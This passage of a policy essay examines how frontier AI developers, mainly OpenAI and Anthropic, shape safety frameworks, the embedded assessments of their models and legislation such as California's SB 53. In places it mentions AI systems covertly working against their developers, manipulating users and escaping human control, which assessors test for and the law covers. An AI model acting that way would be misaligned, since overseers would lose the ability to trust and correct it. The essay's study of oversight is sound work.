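| Emotional dependence | Neither | No threshold | No threshold |
| Discrimination | Neither | No threshold | No threshold |

All three companies cover weapons and automated AI research but leave out dependence and discrimination. They differ on which other dangers to cover, so they evidently didn't just copy one another.

When OpenAI tracks a danger, it commits to having an internal Safety Advisory Group review the test results before release. If a model's ability reaches the High level, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and must halt further development until it has worked out what they should be.

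In August 2026 these rules began to delay OpenAI's work and raise its costs. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the covered work by about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the attack on Hugging Face as a second reason for this caution, in addition to the Critical threshold.

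OpenAI keeps considerable discretion even over tracked dangers. Its leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

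The framework gives no reason to delay a model over a danger in neither group. OpenAI may still forbid a use in its terms of service, train the model to refuse it, or look for misuse after release.

### Five criteria

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
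- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about this outcome, at this scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this early step of setting scope and criteria determines which kinds of impact a company emphasises. Suppose that dependence on a chatbot costs ten million people $1,000 each in lost work. The damage would be $10 billion, at most a twentieth of what OpenAI counts as severe. It would also build up slowly, and users could in principle recover. Biased hiring software would probably fail OpenAI's criteria too, if only because employers discriminated long before 2021. These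 criteria exclude almost any harm that is spread thinly over many people, though they don't name any such harm.

OpenAI sensibly justifies the high bar by saying that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its other safety measures address many lesser harms. It acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly inspired the criteria, so Meta's idea of what deserves tracking has influenced OpenAI's.

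### How persuasion came off OpenAI's list

Persuasion was one of four categories in the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had risen to medium on persuasion by April 2025. Under the old rule, a rise to the next level could have blocked a release.

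That month OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It wrote that its framework covered only what it defined as severe harms, and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion." It thought many of these risks needed solutions from society as a whole, and said it supported state laws on labelling AI content. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, by setting written rules for how its models behave, and by investigating misuse, including covert influence operations.

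Several critics thought OpenAI had misjudged where harm could arise. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems seemed to be getting closer to posing them.

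The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but denied that this excused OpenAI. He was especially unhappy that OpenAI hadn't even made persuasion a Research Category. The criteria don't easily explain this omission, because OpenAI created the Research Categories for abilities that don't meet all of them. It moved nuclear weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study that danger without classified information.

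One safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the change in comments to Goldman and Kahn. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation. He also said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more ambivalent than the other dangers. This last point has some merit, since a chatbot uses the same ability to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory as to talk them into one.

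### What later experiments found

The argument about measurement looks weaker now. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Researchers can therefore measure at least some kinds of persuasion against a human standard, much as OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against what a novice could do without it.

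*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

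This result gives OpenAI some support. It suggests that a company or government that secretly biased a popular assistant would have very little influence on a subject like this. An open campaign could achieve much more, but people would know that someone was trying to persuade them, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its tools for political campaigning. Neither experiment shows anything close to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Together, they are a good reason to study persuasion, but rather weak grounds for treating it like a biological weapon. Placing persuasion in a Research Category would have fit that evidence well.

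The category doesn't seem to have returned. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because of Astra's cyber abilities and the break-in at Hugging Face. Two weeks later it was still applying the old framework to Astra. Manipulation has come back in a narrower sense, as one of the bad behaviours OpenAI's alignment tests look for. Those tests can detect a model that manipulates people against its developer's wishes, which is a different problem from a model that persuades people because a paying customer wants it to.

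### Persuasion and the four tests

OpenAI had an interest in dropping persuasion as a category, since a higher rating could have delayed a product. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which strengthens that interest but offers little evidence about its motives in April 2025. The removal is unusually easy to identify because OpenAI published it with a change log. Radsch, Etzioni, Bogen and Mowshowitz all said they wanted persuasion to stay on the list.

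The last test needs a comparison with other institutions, which at first seemed to be going the same way. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes that similar frameworks at other companies did not cover persuasion at the time. Goldman and Kahn report that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI had made testing for disinformation voluntary. But the final code, of July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation two months later.

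The issue therefore got further where OpenAI had less control, and the case passes all four tests. OpenAI also signed the European code, so it has promised European regulators an assessment that its own framework no longer requires. Google DeepMind's choice complicates the usual explanation. Google earns most of its money from advertising and has at least as much to gain from persuasive AI, yet it added the harm that OpenAI had removed. The evidence shows that one developer could take a harm off its own list, but not that developers as a group kept it off the wider agenda.

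### Young users and emotional dependence

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it wrote that it would continue to study how its models affect emotional well-being, and that this work would also be outside the framework. Four months later, in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his confidant and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Another parent, Megan Garcia, had already sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son.

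The press covered both cases at length. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company. Raine's father and Garcia testified in the Senate the same month.

OpenAI acted fairly quickly. By the end of September it had introduced parental controls, which let a parent set quiet hours, turn off some features and receive an alert if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. In October it appointed a council of experts on well-being and added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs on new models. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That was about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users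 it reported at the time.

Dependence is the clearest example of a harm that outsiders forced a developer to address. Computer scientists had largely neglected it, but within weeks of the lawsuit OpenAI was building features and tests for it.

OpenAI mostly set the terms itself. It defined emotional reliance, wrote the tests and reported that an updated model gave about 80% fewer undesirable answers, but it didn't say what result would stop a release. Parental controls work only if the teenager accepts the parent's invitation. OpenAI makes the decisions, with advice from the council. Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters that November, even though these conversations were its main product.

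OpenAI's policy documents also combine protection with access. *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025) argues that teenagers should have broad access to AI at home and at school, and that they need to be taught how to use it. A year later, in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the company endorsed "strong, enforceable protections" for young people and continued access to tools for learning and creativity. It wants safeguards suited to a user's age, tools for parents, regular risk assessments and "meaningful accountability", though it doesn't specify to whom or for what. Few parents would object to these measures, but lawmakers who started from the parents' complaint might first consider whether a chatbot should offer a child companionship at all.

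More encouragingly, OpenAI says in the same announcement that it has signed an international charter on children and AI and pledged $2 million to a network of researchers, who keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive results. The sum is about a quarter of what OpenAI gave to outside alignment research that year, but the conditions are good. OpenAI's safety news page, *Safety*, also lists an October 2026 report on new protections for teenagers, so the company now calls this subject safety even though its framework doesn't cover it.

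Parents could succeed where critics of persuasion failed because a parent can sue under existing law, and a court will eventually have to decide, whatever the company thinks of the question. In the agenda-setter model, a good fallback like this leaves the developer less room. Propaganda makes many people's beliefs slightly worse and gives none of them much of a case. A job applicant rejected by biased software does have a case, but often doesn't know it. In Gary, too, outside pressure put smoke on the agenda, and US Steel still influenced what the ordinance required.

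### What company researchers may publish

Developers' own researchers are often the first to know about a harm, and people outside the company can press for action only if they know about it too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former researchers described a stricter review, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said the company had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. The company also reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared seeming to start a feud.

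Google DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and that its new policies still allowed researchers to do so. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. Most of the new rules have an obvious commercial purpose. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, so Google has reason to be more careful. The blocked papers are more worrying, if the accounts of them are accurate, because they described faults rather than trade secrets. The blocking of the paper on ChatGPT also suggests that rivals may avoid embarrassing each other even without an agreement to do so.

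*Wired* reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter believed the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. One who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, because it was putting the technology into the world, should also build solutions. OpenAI told *Wired* that the team's work had expanded and that it does rigorous research on both benefits and disruption.

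Kwon's reason is respectable for a company, but it makes a poor rule for publishing because findings without a remedy have to wait while those with one pass easily. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this pattern in social media, where Facebook published studies of measures that had reduced hate speech. They know of no paper by the company on measures that failed or made things worse. The published record may therefore be misleading even if each study in it is correct.

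Companies have also been accused of suppressing research. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality headsets. They said its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, though the company said she had resigned.

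Nobody outside the companies can tell how often studies are suppressed. Employees need approval to publish and usually sign nondisclosure agreements, so outsiders learn of a suppressed study only through a leak. Leaks are a poor sample, because unhappy employees choose what to leak. But the known cases show that the kind of act the second test requires has occurred, and in several of them the people who wanted the issue raised were company employees.

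### Who can see how people use chatbots

A university researcher who wants to know whether heavy use of a chatbot makes people lonelier needs records of what people say to it over months or years, and the companies hold those records. Strauss and colleagues found that few papers study released systems, and recommended that developers give outsiders access to such data. The main developers still mostly publish their own summaries instead.

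These summaries can be informative. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which Cunningham co-wrote, classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. In a study the same year, Anthropic found that users sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude. Because one company counted messages and the other conversations, an outsider can't tell whether the two products differ or only the definitions do. An average is also a poor guide to the people most at risk. The total could be the same if 1% of users sent all the companionship messages and spent most of their time with ChatGPT on companionship.

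The companies have a strong reason for not sharing the data, which is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and removing names from a conversation doesn't always hide who wrote it. Both companies had software sort the conversations so their researchers didn't have to read them. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the data to themselves, since rivals would pay a great deal to see what customers want.

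Privacy doesn't rule out every form of access. In a copyright case brought by newspapers and authors, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite the company's privacy objections. The court restricted who could see the conversations, and a research institute could adopt similar restrictions. But researchers usually have no one who can compel a developer to cooperate, as the judge could in this case.

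Partnerships with outside researchers are the usual alternative. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. OpenAI separately analysed millions of real conversations. This work was useful, and the results were unfavourable to ChatGPT. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that experiments in which people give up social media for a few weeks can miss harms that took years to develop, and a four-week chatbot study has the same weakness. Outside researchers also depend on the company being willing to work with them again.

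According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, most social media companies gave researchers extensive access to data in the mid-2010s but later restricted it, which made studies that relied on the data harder or impossible to do. AI developers have given researchers less access to begin with. Even basic facts about how they build models can be hard to get. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquires its training data.

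### Assessors inside OpenAI

Developers have been more willing to let outsiders examine their models than to let them examine their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check the company's claims and protect against blind spots. Until late 2026, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. They could see how a model answered, but not how OpenAI had trained it or what its agents did inside the company.

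After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said it would set up a programme for independent evaluators, and in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" to the company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, provides a standard for judging what the companies did next. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and clear ways to escalate a dispute.

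OpenAI soon published its own view of what assessors should do. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles. The first area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It consists of specific claims that evidence can test. Assessors would also try to get past the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers would have time to fix problems assessors found before the findings were published, and could request redactions.

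In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | May publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
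| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | May publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

#### Who sets the scope

OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed on a subject with each. Apollo will test four claims, one of which is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. An assessor in this position is like the legislator in the agenda-setter model, who can accept or reject a proposal but not write one. Nobody has to examine a danger that none of the claims cover.

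The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Apollo Research itself proposed testing developers' claims in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot. Apollo adapted the method from auditing in other industries. METR has more freedom. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run and decides what to search for.

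All four pilots concern alignment, monitoring or the inner workings of models, and none examines dependence, biased decisions or what persuasive customers might do with a model. But GovAI recommended starting with three very similar subjects: the monitoring of agents inside the company, their security controls and permissions, and alignment. The assessors had also worked on such subjects for years. So OpenAI's interests may explain the limits on access better than they explain the choice of topic.

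#### What assessors can see

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions for outside access. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from safety cases. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

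Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people for four months, also under agreed limits. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that employees matter because they tell investigators what they are missing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

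OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they can use a set procedure to ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. A company also has good reasons not to show visitors every message, since many concern customers, staff or security.

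Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wasn't persuaded. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may have a grievance, but as OpenAI's technical contact for two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, he also knew what earlier investigators had needed. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, though he welcomes the pilots and thinks the assessors are well chosen.

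#### Who can delay or change a report

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Confidential material and unfavourable findings may be hard to separate in practice, because the best evidence of a serious fault is likely to be confidential. The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter even more, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI had not released.

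Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, which lets it learn things that the public can't. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so Transluce has no outside body to turn to under the agreement if it loses there.

The most useful term, which places little burden on OpenAI, is that Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo may likewise explain how redactions limit its findings, and may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee said. Bachrach and Baratz had to infer nondecisions from the grievances and obstacles around them. If assessors keep such a record, outsiders will instead have a list of questions that assessors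 asked and OpenAI declined to let them answer. Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027 at the earliest, and its fuller assessment is due to follow early that year, though the two sides have yet to settle the details.

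## Whose words policy uses

A definition in a statute settles which companies have duties and which events count as disasters, and it is much harder to change than the conditions OpenAI offers assessors, which the company can revise with every new pilot. If developers have agenda power over policy, it should show in the words legislators use, because a legislator who adopts a company's term may also adopt its idea of the problem. For several of these terms, we can find out who used them early, who employed those people, and which government adopted them.

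### How "frontier AI" reached governments

People in the industry called their leading models "frontier" models before a July 2023 paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the word a policy term. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI. Of the five other main authors, two worked for OpenAI and one for Google DeepMind. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) that could pose severe risks to public safety. An appendix gave 10^26 training operations as an example of a simple threshold.

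Later that month four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its definition covered models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and can "perform a wide variety of tasks", but didn't mention danger. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. For its November summit at Bletchley Park, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can "perform a wide variety of tasks" and match or exceed the most advanced models at the time. The British drafters almost certainly consulted the Forum's text. At Bletchley, four months after the paper, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that used the term.

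Regulators who target "frontier AI" choose which harms to address by choosing which models to cover. A program that only ranks job applicants is neither general-purpose nor near the limit of current capability, so a rule on frontier AI doesn't cover it, however unfair it is. But the companies didn't create the term alone. GovAI grew out of the same Oxford circle as Bostrom's work, and people who had worked on the term moved into policy along with it. Jade Leung, one of the two main authors from OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British institute, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the European code of practice.

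### From a company's policy to a legal duty

The company safety framework began with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic credited ideas from ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, and modelled its safety levels on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Within about six weeks, the British government asked leading companies to publish similar policies and put "responsible capability scaling" first in its own list of good practice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. In July 2025, the European code required its signatories to have a framework, and that September California's SB 53 legally required the largest developers to have one.

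The duty became stricter at each step, but developers still write their own frameworks. An analysis for the California State Assembly says that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks, so they can lower their legal risk by promising less.

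*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends this arrangement as a way out of a dilemma. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 relies on the companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and publish the evidence, and it gives public bodies power to check. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up in 2024. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, credited that group for the new provisions. Much of SB 53 therefore came directly from a panel of academics, though the practice they recommended had started in the companies.

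### How large a catastrophe has to be

The term "catastrophic risk" is older than any frontier developer. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which suggested a rough scale for the term. Anthropic used a much lower figure in its 2023 policy. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm", and SB 53 returned to "catastrophic risk". In October 2026 the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft used the same figures as SB 53.

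| Text | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | 10 million would count, 10,000 would not | $10 trillion would count, $10 billion would not |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion |

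Anthropic may have supplied the term to California, but SB 53 sets the damage threshold at no more than a two-hundredth of what Anthropic had in mind in 2023. A lower threshold gives developers more to plan for and report.

The law also covers only harm from a single incident in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. These three kinds of conduct are close to the dangers that company frameworks track. If a chatbot contributed to sixty separate suicides in a year, the deaths would exceed the law's threshold, but it would not cover them because there would be no single incident and none of the three kinds of conduct.

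California did act on such deaths, however. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which makes companies that offer companion chatbots adopt procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New civil-rights regulations on hiring software took effect the same month. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the penalties in SB 53, but an injured user can sue under SB 243, so people harmed in the ways the displacement argument describes got a remedy that SB 53 doesn't contain. They got it under names other than "AI safety", which suggests that the companies' narrow use of that phrase didn't stop the legislature from acting on other harms.

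### Where the line at 10^26 falls

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer operations than that. The law's definition therefore excludes those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

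Developers train a model on a huge quantity of text and then train it further, for example by reinforcement learning. *SB 53* counts the operations from both the original run and the later stages. If the original run takes 7 × 10^25 operations and the later stages take 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the law's threshold even though neither part exceeds it alone. If Kaplan had counted only the original run, many Claude models might still be frontier models under the law. But according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes later training. So these models do seem to fall below the threshold.

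The law covers Anthropic anyway. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, even one model using more than 10^26 operations. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded that threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, which Anthropic easily exceeds. Anthropic evidently considers itself covered, since it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

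The computing threshold still matters because some duties apply only to models above it. A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but not when it releases an equally capable model trained with less computing than the threshold. Anthropic publishes reports on such models voluntarily. A company that had trained only models below the threshold would have no duties as a frontier developer, even if its models were as dangerous as some of Anthropic's.

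Outsiders could not have worked this out, since by Kaplan's account public estimates of Claude's training have typically been too high. In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California's Department of Technology lists the criteria for its yearly review of the definitions. One is whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered, and the current threshold does badly on it.

Developers did not design the threshold as a loophole. When *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested 10^26 operations and President Biden put that figure in an executive order that October, no known model had reached it. Developers then learned to get more out of the same amount of computing, so many current models fall below a threshold meant to cover future ones. Kaplan's disclosure also gives California its best reason so far to change the definition.

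### When a legislator took the companies at their word

SB 1047 shows how developers' ideas can end up in legislation they oppose. The bill used the threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a training cost of more than $100 million. It would have required a written safety and security protocol much like the frameworks that companies were publishing voluntarily. It also included provisions the voluntary versions lacked, such as outside audits, a means of shutting the model down, and lawsuits by the Attorney General. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although they had all promised in Seoul to write frameworks of this kind.

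Most of the companies got the result they wanted, though they could not prevent others from using their concepts. In his veto, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the 2025 law a "pared-down successor". While SB 53 was in the legislature, its author responded to objections by dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

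This is roughly what the agenda-setter model predicts. Newsom had already vetoed a similar bill, and California would have no law of this kind if the new one failed, so Wiener had good reason to accept a weaker bill. Anthropic endorsed it and said it would formalise what leading developers already did.

The weaker version spread. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. But a first law can also make a second one easier. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that in September 2026 the state created a certificate for independent AI auditors, with a full register due by 2029, though it doesn't yet require anyone to hire one. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s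 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft bill that the press obtained in October 2026 is more direct evidence of influence than borrowed words, because Anthropic wrote the text itself. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that federal policymakers had wanted to know what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Since these offices had apparently asked for a text, Anthropic came close to setting their agenda.

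The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses those figures to define what a developer has to plan for. They are much harder to meet as a condition for stopping a release, since officials would have to show the danger before any harm had happened. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said within days that it would revise the text.

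David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the draft from the other side, for covering too many companies. The draft classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of California's figure. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he returned to the point and compared the proposed threshold with leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher.

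Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure cast doubt on that comparison. If some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 isn't absurdly low. Sacks may still be right about the burden on small companies, and this episode fits the entry-barrier argument better than any other. However, the lower threshold would also cover many of Anthropic's own models that California's does not, which would be odd if Anthropic wanted to burden only its rivals. Anthropic knew which of its models each threshold would cover when it wrote the draft, and the congressional offices probably did not.

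The leak changed the outcome. While only a few offices had Anthropic's draft, it was the only version under consideration, and people who wanted a stricter bill couldn't object to a text they hadn't seen. Once the leak let them object, the company backed down on part of the draft. Drafts that never leak may therefore have more effect than this one, but there is no way to count them.

### Governments that stopped talking about safety

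Developers can have little say in the words governments use, as the renaming of two public bodies shows. In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Trump administration disliked the word "safety" for its own political reasons, and there is no sign that developers asked for the change.

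The two governments dropped the word but kept most of the risks on the companies' list. The American centre was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the British institute kept working on the same dangers. Ministers explicitly removed bias, whereas the company frameworks only fail to mention discrimination. Conservative hostility to work on bias seems enough to explain the removal, at least in the American case, though a critic could say that the companies had made it easier by treating bias as a separate subject.

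The international summits moved away from safety too. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the final statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. The American and British governments refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Anthropic's Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it gave too little attention to the risks of fast progress. His criticism is evidence that developers do not control the agenda of these meetings.

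India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its main themes were development and access to AI. Leading developers signed a set of "frontier" commitments there, as they had in Seoul, but the host government had changed the subjects to sharing aggregate data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

### Lobbyists and elections

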